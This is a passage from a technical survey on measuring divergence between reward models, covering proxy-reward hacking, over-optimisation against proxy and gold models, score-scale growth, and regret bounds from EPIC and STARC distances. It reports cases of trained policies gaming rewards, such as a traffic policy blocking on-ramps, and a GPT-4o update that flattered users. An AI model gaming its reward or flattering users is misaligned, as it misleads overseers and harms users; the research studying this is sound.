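A penalty of the same general kind worked in a later study, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). The paper defines a usable proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions of a "base policy", such as typical human driving. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars drove normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept the traffic on the motorway fast and left the other cars waiting indefinitely.

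Laidlaw and colleagues compared two ways of keeping a policy near the base policy. One penalises differences in the actions the two policies choose in the same state, as RLHF does. The other penalises differences in state visitation, meaning how much time each policy spends in each state, with later steps discounted. The two can give different results because small changes in actions add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same action probabilities as the base policy, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range.

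The table gives the true reward, in thousands, for two of their environments. The chi-squared divergence in the fourth row is the ratio of the policy's visit frequency to the base policy's, averaged over the policy's states, minus one. It penalises visits to states that are rare under the base policy more heavily than KL does.

| Training | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
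| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| KL penalty on visited states and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

In the glucose task, penalising divergence in actions gave no improvement over the base policy, while penalising divergence in visitation recovered most of the possible gain. But both results use the best of several penalty weights, and choosing the best weight requires the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also estimated the visitation divergence with a classifier, but retrained it as the policy changed. Tien and colleagues left theirs fixed, which may be why their policy could exploit it.

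*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation with the proxy. The correlation doesn't limit the true reward in states the base policy never visits, so the true reward there can be arbitrarily bad. This generalizes the Mirage problem. The paper's method trains the policy against the worst case on the states the base policy does visit, and it achieved better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all five test environments.

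A visitation penalty also discourages good changes, since a real improvement may take the policy as far from its starting point as a hack does. Suppose the best honest policy gains 2 points at a divergence of 4, and a hacking policy gains 10 points at a divergence of 5. The honest policy beats the starting policy only if the penalty weight is below 0.5, and it beats the hacking policy only if the weight is above 8, so no weight makes it the best of the three.

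Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, often found this situation in four gridworlds. They checked whether any weight on the visitation KL would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the starting policy and a hacking policy. For policies that usually took the best action and sometimes a random one, such a weight existed for 40% of seeds in one task, 50% in another and none in the other two. With a softer rule for choosing actions, it existed for every seed in one task and for none in the other three. The paper proposes a competing method, and its tasks are tiny, but the results show that visitation divergence alone can't separate hacking from improvement.

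### The same problem in language models

For a chatbot that answers single prompts, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because there are no transitions, but the coverage problem remains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses, while RLHF applies the reward model only to responses from the current policy. If the two sets differ substantially, benchmark accuracy may be misleading.

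In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a reversal much like the one in Tien and colleagues' experiments. They trained language models to judge which of two stories was better. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings from a larger reference model.

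Distribution shift is only one possible cause of the reversal. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the reference is itself a learned model, which agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. A limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues compared the judges' accuracy on fixed pairs with the quality of the final policies, but did not measure the judges' accuracy on the policies' own stories. Their experiment therefore supports the practical warning but does not show that distribution shift caused the reversal.

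*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) made that measurement for questions with an answer key, checking the reward on all 25,600 responses that the policy produced in each training run. The reward is a probability that the answer is correct. On average, it differed from the actual success rate by 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more standard judge built on the same model. The gap did not grow during training, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. So a reward model can remain reliable on a changing policy's responses, at least where answers are clearly right or wrong.

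### Building the list

For a chatbot, a sensible approach is to use one set of prompts and collect responses from the model before RLHF, the policies trained on each reward model, and some checkpoints saved during training. If full training is too expensive, one can draw 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and keep those that each reward model scores highest. These give an early indication of how each reward model will change the policy, but they miss responses that the starting model would almost never write. For a robot, rollouts from both trained policies can supplement a mixture of expert and random behaviour.

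Computing the divergence separately for each source is worthwhile because a pooled figure can hide an error that is common in one source and rare in the rest. In the vacuum example, the distance falls from 0.56 to 0.03 when the share of states behind the sofa falls from 10% to 0.01%. A combined figure is also necessary because a reward model may overrate all of one policy's responses equally if they share a flaw. That error appears only when the softmax also includes other responses to the same prompt.

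## Reading a divergence that rises during training

At least four different measurements can produce a rising curve labelled "KL" or "divergence".

| What the curve compares | What changes during training | What a rise can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models at successive checkpoints, on fixed states | Both reward models | Larger scores, drifting offsets or different rankings |
| One reward model and its own earlier version, on fixed states | That reward model | Almost any learning |
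| Two finished reward models, on the outputs of a policy in training | The outputs | The policy has reached outputs that the two models score differently |
| A policy and its own starting point | The policy | Any change in the policy's behaviour |

The policy's KL from its starting point is the most familiar of these divergences, because RLHF usually penalises it. It involves no second reward model, so it doesn't directly measure whether two reward models disagree. It is also a poor measure of how hard a policy has optimised its reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the KL but not the score, and that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of the three explains that they used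 KL mostly because earlier work had.

A reward model's KL from its own earlier version can rise even if its ranking of the states doesn't change. If the scores (0, 1, 2, 3) double, the softmax KL from the old scores to the new ones is 0.21 nats, and if they quadruple it is 1.10.

The KL divergence between two reward models, measured at successive checkpoints, usually starts near zero because an untrained scoring layer gives the two responses in a pair almost the same score. Some rise is therefore expected during training, even when both models are learning the same thing.

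### Growing scores

We can compare the original scores in the four-state example, (0, 1, 2, 3), with the copy that swaps the top two states, (0, 1, 3, 2), first as they are and then with both sets of scores multiplied by 2 and by 4. The last column shows the same comparison for the copy that swaps the bottom two states.

| Both models' scores multiplied by | Softmax KL, top swap | Preference KL, top swap | Softmax KL, bottom swap |
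|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 3.85 | 0.65 | 0.001 |

Each model's ranking stays the same from row to row. Kendall's tau is 0.67 throughout, and softmax KL on standardised scores stays at 0.32 for the top swap and 0.05 for the bottom swap. Someone who saw only the raw softmax KL for the top swap would think that the models had moved nine times further apart. When the models share a top state, larger scores lower the raw KL, so a falling KL doesn't show growing agreement either.

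For longer lists there is a useful approximation. Suppose that two models' scores for many responses to one prompt roughly follow a joint bell curve, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $\rho$. Subtract each model's mean. Weighting the responses by the first model's softmax then raises the average of $r_1$ to $s_1^2$ and the average of $r_2$ to $\rho s_1 s_2$, and $\ln(Z_2/Z_1)$ is $\tfrac12(s_2^2 - s_1^2)$. Putting these into the formula for softmax KL at temperature 1 gives

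$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P_2) \approx \tfrac12(s_1 - s_2)^2 + s_1 s_2 (1-\rho),$$

which is half the variance of the difference between the two scores. The left-hand term measures the mismatch in scale. The right-hand term measures disagreement about the responses, multiplied by the scale.

| Situation | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $\rho$ | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Both scales double | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
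| Correlation falls | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| One scale doubles | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

A rise from 0.10 to 0.40 nats could thus mean that the models now disagree much more, or that both models' scores have doubled. We can distinguish these cases using the standard deviations and the correlation, but not from the KL alone. The approximation is less accurate when scores have a long upper tail, as many real scores do.

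### Why preference training keeps enlarging scores

The training loss for a pair is $-\ln\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Its slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, which has a magnitude of 0.27 when $\Delta$ is 1, 0.05 when it is 3 and 0.007 when it is 5. The slope never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart even after the model ranks the pair correctly.

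Disagreement among annotators can stop the scores from growing. If the same pair came up many times and annotators chose the better response 73% of the time, the loss would be lowest at a score gap of 1. But many datasets contain each pair only once. A network flexible enough to rank every training pair correctly can then always lower its loss by scaling up all its scores. The final scale depends on the length of training and on any penalty for large scores. Gleave and colleagues used such a penalty for their preference model and found that its exact weight had little effect beyond largely setting the scale of the output.

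Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked at where in the network the growth happens. A reward model's score is the dot product of the scoring layer's weights $w$ and a hidden state $h$, the vector that the language model computes for a prompt and response. The gap for a pair is

$$\Delta = w \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}).$$

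In models with one to three billion parameters, the length of $w$ stayed close to its initial value of 1, while the distance between the two hidden states grew steadily during training, much more for some pairs than for others. Checking the size of the scoring layer would therefore not reveal this growth.

*When Distance Distracts* explains part of this unevenness. For the scoring layer, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of a pair's update is

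$$\sigma(-\Delta) \times \lVert h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rVert,$$

the prediction error times the distance between the hidden states. For the rest of the network they derive an upper bound of the same form. Suppose that the model correctly ranks a refusal above a harmful answer, with a gap of 2 and hidden states 10 apart. The update has size $0.12 \times 10 = 1.2$. Suppose that it also ranks a subtly broken program above a working one by 1 point, with hidden states only 1 apart. That update has size $0.73 \times 1 = 0.73$, so the pair that the model gets wrong has the smaller effect.

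Dividing by a standard deviation removes only a factor common to all the scores, so uneven growth still affects the measured KL. If one model's scores change from (0, 1, 2, 3) to (0, 1, 2, 6), its ranking stays the same, but the KL between the standardised old and new scores is 0.06 nats rather than 0.

### Offsets, changed states and noise

Preference training doesn't determine the zero point of a reward model's scores, so the zero point can drift. Applying a softmax to each prompt's scores separately cancels the drift, but it still affects the KL divergence between score distributions and plots of two models' average scores. When both reward models are fixed, using the same prompts at every checkpoint keeps the difference between their zero points constant.

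The divergence between two reward models can rise during training even if neither model has changed, because the policy may start to visit different states. In the vacuum-cleaner example, the divergence rises when the policy starts to visit the spot behind the sofa.

Reward models for language are sensitive to much smaller shifts. Hong and colleagues trained reward models on responses from 17 language models, using another reward model in place of human judgement. When the prompts were new but the responses came from the same 17 models, Kendall's tau between a learned reward and the reward model used as the judge was 0.705. It fell to 0.587 when the responses came from four other language models. *reWordBench* (2025) found that even rewriting the inputs in ways that preserve their meaning or ranking makes leading reward models substantially less accurate.

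Larger scores also make the estimate noisier, as a lower temperature does, because a few top-scoring responses dominate it. A raw KL curve can therefore become more jagged late in training. Scoring fewer responses at later checkpoints has a similar effect.

### A diagnostic procedure

These checks separate the causes, and all but the last need no new training runs.

1. Use the same prompts and responses at every checkpoint. Any change on this fixed list comes from the reward models.
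2. Compute softmax KL on raw and on standardised scores, and plot each model's standard deviation separately.
3. For each prompt, compute Kendall's tau and note whether both models pick the same top response. Average both figures over prompts.
4. Repeat the comparison on fresh responses from the current policy to the same prompts.
5. Compute the same figures for two seeds of one training recipe, at the same checkpoint.

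The table shows how to read the results from the fixed list.

| Raw KL | Standardised KL | Agreement on rankings | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat | Flat | The scores have grown, with no sign of different preferences |
| Rises | Falls | Rises | The models are learning a similar ranking while their scores grow |
| Rises | Rises | Flat | The spacing has changed: some responses have pulled away from the rest |
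| Rises or flat | Rises | Top choices agree less often | The models now favour different responses |
| Flat | Flat | Tau falls, top choices agree as often | Low-scoring responses or near-ties have changed places |

Larger scores can affect a policy even if the ranking stays the same. If training subtracts a fixed-weight KL penalty from the reward, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the weight, so the policy moves further from its starting point.

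If the KL changes on the fresh responses but not on the fixed list, the policy has moved to responses on which the two models differ. When a team also retrains the reward models during training, it can score both sets of responses with both generations of models. Suppose the KL on old responses is 0.10 nats with the old models and 0.12 with the new ones, while the KL on new responses is 0.35 with the old models and 0.38 with the new ones. Nearly all of the rise from 0.10 to 0.38 then comes from the change in responses.

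Fresh responses become more alike in quality as a policy settles on one style, and near-ties are harder to rank. Suppose each model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with variance 1. If quality has variance 4, the correlation between the models is $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. If its variance shrinks to 1, the correlation falls to $1/(1+1) = 0.5$, although neither model makes larger errors than before. Dividing the scores by a standard deviation recomputed on the fresh responses would turn this drop into a higher KL. It is better to keep the divisor from the fixed list and to mix in some responses from the starting policy.

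The seed baseline has to come from the same stage of training, because two runs of one recipe may also drift apart as their scores grow. A baseline from a later stage would make the divergence look too small, and one from an earlier stage would make it look too large. If all the measures stay within the range of the seed pairs, they give no evidence that a change in the recipe or data had an effect.

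### Reward-model checkpoints in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether a distance between rewards tracks the behaviour of policies during reward-model training. In the PointMaze task, they saved checkpoints of their four reward models and measured each checkpoint's EPIC distance from the true reward on the mixture of random and expert behaviour. They also trained a policy on each checkpoint and recorded its regret, the return it lost under the true reward.

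EPIC distance and regret moved closely together. The regression and preference models quickly reached low values of both, while the two adversarial models took longer and were less stable. Larger scores alone could not have raised the distance, because EPIC ignores scale.

However, each checkpoint came from a single seed, and the models went from useless to either good or still bad, a wide range that is easier for any measure to track. The two rival distances in the paper also tracked regret, even though both had given large distances to equivalent hand-written rewards elsewhere. The experiment supports using EPIC to see whether a reward model is still improving by a large amount, but it is weaker evidence about small rises late in training. It also needed the true reward, and the distance between two learned models can shrink or grow without either getting closer to the true reward.

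### Two halves of one dataset

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic experiment that needed no true reward. The researchers split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained policies to score well on one, the "train" model, and used the other, the "test" model, only to score the results. They repeated this for seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

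Early in training the two reward models gave the policy similar average scores. After about 150,000 training samples the train model's average rose above the test model's. The gap appeared in all of the runs, sooner or later, and larger reward models were more robust. (The plot has the square root of a KL divergence along one axis, but that is the policy's KL from its starting point.)

Both reward models were finished before policy training began, so their scores and rankings for given responses did not change. If the train model's scores had been 20% larger everywhere, the gap would have grown from the beginning, in proportion to the policy's gains. Bai and colleagues conclude that the policy had exploited errors in the train model. A similar gap could appear if the train model's scores were stretched at the top of its range, even if both models ranked the responses the same way. Computing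 Kendall's tau on responses from late in training would test for this.

The gap also doesn't measure errors that the two models share. Both learned from the same pool of crowdworkers and mostly from the same language models' responses, and Bai and colleagues warn that the two models' failures may be correlated. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at the reward model's task, even on held-out prompts, but that task no longer matches what users want. A reward model trained on the other half of the data is a good check for errors peculiar to one half, but a weak check for a bias in the data as a whole, such as a preference for long answers.

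Human judgements can reveal shared errors. In a separate run, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the policy at different stages of training. The policy improved a great deal, but its ratings did not match the reward model's predictions, in significant part because of distribution shift. They also tested their final reward model on comparisons from three successively better sets of responses. Its accuracy was 74% on the original responses, 70% on responses that an earlier reward model had selected, and 67% on responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so agreement should fall somewhat as a policy improves.

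### Proxy and gold reward models

Gao and colleagues avoided the shared-error problem by defining one reward model as the ground truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

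Before comparing the curves, they put the scores on a common scale. They shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, gave the gold scores a variance of 1, and rescaled the proxies to fit the gold model's predicted preferences. The proxies needed rescaling because the gold model always picked the response it scored higher, however small the difference. Its labels therefore contained no disagreement that would limit how far apart a proxy scored two responses.

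The proxy score kept climbing during optimisation, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the policy's KL from its starting point, two formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy draws $n$ responses and returns the one that the proxy scores highest, and its KL is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is a gold score of 1 at a KL of 4 nats, which corresponds to about 148 responses. At 60,000 responses, the KL is 10 nats and the gold score has fallen to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data from up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed its predictions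 for up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ to produce the same gain or the same harm, so a policy KL that is dangerous with one method can be harmless with the other. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead of KL. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL, although Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their settings.

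A growing gap between proxy and gold does not by itself mean that the policy is getting worse. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both with bell-shaped distributions and averages of zero. Among responses with proxy score $p$, the average gold score is then

$$p \times \frac{\text{variance of gold}}{\text{variance of gold} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, raising the proxy score from 0 to 4 raises the gold score from 0 to 2, so the gap grows to 2 while the policy keeps improving. The gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they conclude that this simple kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation. When two fixed reward models are plotted, the direction of the held-out score is therefore more informative than the size of the gap. A held-out score that is lower but still rising is consistent with the policy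 selecting responses that the proxy happens to overrate, while a falling score suggests that the policy is getting worse, at least by the held-out model's measure.

Proxies with more parameters or more training data led to higher gold scores, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. The size of the policy mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Lambert notes that real reward models diverge slightly differently, because the gold model is only a stand-in for people.

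### Score scale and over-optimisation since then

Later work extended these experiments and linked over-optimisation to the growth of scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. These methods use the policy's log probabilities, compared with those of its starting point, as the reward. A held-out judge is even more necessary here because there is no separate reward model to track across checkpoints.

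Hong and colleagues repeated the proxy-and-gold design with newer open models. They trained one proxy in the usual way and another with a penalty on the square of the average score in each training batch, then trained a policy against each. Both policies kept raising the score from their own proxy. Over five passes through the prompts, the gold score of the policy with the ordinary proxy stagnated in the second half, while the other policy's kept rising.

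They attribute the difference to the smaller spread of hidden states in the penalised model. The penalty as written acts on the average score rather than the spread, so a batch with scores of 100 and −100 incurs none, but the spread still shrank in their measurements. Their other variants also suggest that score size matters. A loss that pushes scores further apart than the usual loss did worse, and one that stops pushing once the gap reaches a limit sometimes did better. A loss that removed the size of the scores did worse in every test. So the scale of the scores seems to carry some useful information, but its growth can be a symptom of poorer generalisation even when rankings on a familiar list stay the same.

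In a larger test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, overall accuracy on a benchmark was 70.1% without the penalty and 70.2% with it. The penalised model was more accurate on hard pairs (52.1% against 47.8%) and less accurate on easy ones (85.0% against 88.4%). The policy trained with it wrote responses that were 39% shorter and had a slightly higher win rate after correcting for length (9.0% against 8.4%). Another team had released the unpenalised model, so the penalty may not be the only difference between the two reward models.

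Xie and colleagues found that the same penalty did not help in their set-up, where average accuracy was 72.2% with or without it. Their alternative divides each pair's loss by the ratio of the distance between its hidden states to a running average of that distance. This raised accuracy on reasoning pairs from 75.4% to 80.7%. Without the running average, which compensates for the drift in scale during training, accuracy on those pairs fell to 65.0%. They also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 402 responses, equivalent to a policy KL of about 5 nats. A separate gold model scored the adjusted model's choices higher than the ordinary model's. Correcting for scale therefore changed which responses the model preferred, as well as the size of its scores.

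Lambert recounts how OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said. Part of the reward came from a model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other reward signals. The training metrics gave no visible warning, offline benchmarks looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but no test measured flattery. A second reward model trained on the same ratings would probably have scored the flattery highly too, so the divergence between the two could have stayed flat throughout.

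## What a reward difference proves about policies

Inferring a difference in behaviour from a difference between two reward models requires an assumption about how training turns a reward model into a policy. A convenient assumption is that the trained policy chooses each response with probability proportional to its exponentiated reward. The optimum of KL-regularised training, the usual form of RLHF, is a policy of this kind, and the KL divergence between two such policies has an exact formula.

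### Policies that follow the exponentiated reward

KL-regularised training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt $x$ it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The weight $\tau$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* gives the solution, with $\beta$ in place of $1/\tau$:

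$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z_r(x)},$$

where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$\tau \ln Z_r(x) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

Training can change only the KL term, which is zero when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy. It is a softmax over responses, with the penalty weight $\tau$ as its temperature. Any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly $\tau$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_r$.

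Now train two policies from the same reference at the same temperature, one on $r_1$ and one on $r_2$. Write $\Delta = r_1 - r_2$ for the gap between the two scores of a response. The reference policy cancels from the ratio $\pi_1/\pi_2$, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\!\left[\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right] + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\!\left[e^{-\Delta/\tau}\right].$$

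The rewards appear in the KL formula only as $\Delta/\tau$, and both averages are over the first policy's responses. When the reward gaps $\Delta$ are small compared with the temperature $\tau$, the KL is about $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_1}(\Delta)/(2\tau^2)$, so doubling the gaps or halving the temperature quadruples it.

Softmax KL over a list of responses estimates this quantity if the reference policy wrote the responses, the scores are raw and the temperature equals the penalty weight. But the estimate can miss rare responses. Suppose the two reward models agree on everything except one response, which the first policy writes once in a million times and the second model scores $20\tau$ higher than the first does. The second policy then writes that response 99.8% of the time, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2)$ is 6.2 nats. A sample of 1,000 responses from the first policy would almost certainly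 not include it, and the estimate would be 0.

If no response has a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction, there is a guarantee:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2) \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

It follows from Hoeffding's lemma. If a quantity $X$ always lies between $a$ and $b$, then $\ln\mathbb{E}[e^X]$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[X] + (b-a)^2/8$. Here $X$ is $-\Delta/\tau$, which has a range of at most $2\varepsilon/\tau$.

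### Two options that are nearly tied

Suppose one reward model scores two options 1.00 and 0.99, another scores them 0.99 and 1.00, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. The largest gap between the two models' scores for the same option is 0.01 throughout the table.

| Temperature | First option, policy 1 | First option, policy 2 | KL (nats) | Bound on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 49.75% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
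| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 10.0 | 50 |

An observer would need about 60,000 choices at temperature 1 to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of one policy over the other. At temperature 0.001, a single choice usually gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. The reward models are the same in every row, so no measure based on the scores alone can determine whether the policies will behave alike.

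Policies that behave very differently can earn similar scores. Using the second policy instead of the first lowers the score under the first model by 0.00005 at temperature 1 and by 0.01 at temperature 0.001. The second loss is 200 times the first, but it is still only 1% of the score. Whether the loss matters depends on what the scores leave out. If the second option is dangerous and neither model's scores reflect that, the difference between the policies is serious even though both models score the two options almost equally.

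### Tasks with several steps

In a task with transitions, an action also affects later rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard version of this problem. The best policy maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of its choices, which measures how evenly it spreads them. This policy is a softmax, at temperature $\tau$, of action values. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards and entropy bonuses that follow.

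Small reward differences can add up over many steps. If two rewards never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, their action values differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the KL divergence between their policies is at most $\varepsilon^2/\big(2\tau^2(1-\gamma)^2\big)$ in each state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 10,000 times larger than the bound for a single choice.

The shortfall of $\tau$ times the KL also carries over to several steps. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove it at temperature 1. At temperature $\tau$ it reads

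$$(1-\gamma)\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big] = \tau \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

$J$ is the return including the entropy bonuses, $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest $J$, and $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$. To prove this, we write the reward at each step in terms of $\pi^*$ and the best achievable value from the current and next states. These values cancel when summed over a run, in the same way as the potentials in potential shaping, and only the KL terms remain.

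Because this is an equality, regret is proportional to average KL divergence when the temperature and $\gamma$ are fixed. At temperature 1, an average KL of 0.02 nats means a regret of 0.2 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 2 when it is 0.99. The average must be over the states that the tested policy visits. If a robot matches the best policy everywhere in the living room but wanders into the kitchen and gets stuck, its divergence on living-room states would be zero, but its regret could still be large.

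### How far the EPIC bound reaches

The formulas so far apply to policies that keep some randomness. For policies that always take the best action, the KL is often infinite, because one policy takes actions that the other never takes. Regret remains finite, and the published guarantees for EPIC and STARC bound it.

Gleave and colleagues prove that, in a task with finitely many states and actions, using the best policy for $R_B$ instead of the best policy for $R_A$ loses at most

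$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

as measured by $R_A$. The factor $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the reward. The coverage constant $K$ has to be large enough that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. The bound holds whatever the transition probabilities are, and swapping the roles of the rewards gives the same kind of bound under $R_B$.

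A large $K$ can make the bound useless. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only when $16K\lVert R_A\rVert_2 D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$ is below 1. For example, if $\lVert R_A\rVert_2 = 0.5$ and a robot always starts in the same place and follows a fixed route, the bound is informative only when $D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$ is below $1/(8K)$.

| Coverage | $K$ | EPIC distance below which the bound is informative |
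|---|---|---|
| Best conceivable | 1 | 0.125 |
| Spread evenly over a route of 20 different steps | 20 | 0.006 |
| Uniform, with 100 states and 4 actions | 40,000 | 0.000003 |

The 20 appears because $K$ has to be large enough for each time step separately. At any one step the robot makes one particular transition with certainty, but that transition makes up only a twentieth of the sample. Under uniform coverage, $K$ can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions.

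Learned reward models rarely come that close to the true reward. The best one in the PointMaze experiments had an EPIC distance of 0.026 and produced good policies, but the same distance would guarantee nothing for the robot with the 20-step route. This comparison is only indicative, because the maze is continuous and Gleave and colleagues prove a separate version for continuous tasks. The Mirage reward is also consistent with the bound. An expert's transitions hardly ever include the mirage, so $K$ is enormous and the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

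### STARC bounds regret from both sides

Skalse and colleagues define regret more broadly. Take any two policies such that $R_2$ rates the second at least as high as the first, and ask how much switching from the first to the second loses under $R_1$. Let $W$ be the largest such loss over all pairs, and let $M$ be the difference between the best and worst possible returns under $R_1$. For any STARC distance $d$ there are positive constants $L$ and $U$ such that

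$$L\,M\,d(R_1,R_2) \;\le\; W \;\le\; U\,M\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

The upper bound covers half-trained policies as well as optimal ones, because it holds for any starting policy and any apparent improvement. The lower bound means that when the distance is large, at least one apparent improvement is in fact much worse than the policy it started from.

That pair may be very different from the policies people train. In the fruit shop, the user's rewards for apricots, plums and durians are 3, 0 and −3, and the learned rewards are 3, −3 and 0. The worst pair starts with a robot that buys apricots and plums equally often and ends with one that buys only durians. Both policies average 0 under the learned reward, but the user's average reward falls from 1.5 to −3, a loss of 4.5 out of a range of 6. But a robot fully trained on the learned reward buys only apricots while they are in stock, so the user loses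 nothing.

Geometry explains why one number can bound $W$ from both sides. A policy's return is the sum, over transitions, of the reward times how often the policy makes the transition. A reward function therefore works like a direction in the space of achievable behaviour, and a policy's return rises as it moves in that direction. In the shop, the directions of the two reward functions are 60 degrees apart. The wider the angle, the more changes in behaviour raise the return under one reward function and lower it under the other. Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC distance is equivalent to this angle up to constant factors, and so is any other distance that bounds $W$ from both sides.

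The definitions require only that the constant factors $L$ and $U$ exist for the environment and the chosen distance. A STARC distance of 0.1 is therefore better than one of 0.2 in the worst case only if the bounds are tight enough to separate them, and neither distance is a percentage of lost return.

### Whether a reward distance can have a lower bound

Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC for providing neither an upper nor a lower bound. Gleave and colleagues had already conceded that it lacks a lower bound and argued that no reward distance could provide one across arbitrary environments. The two positions are compatible, and Gleave co-authored both papers.

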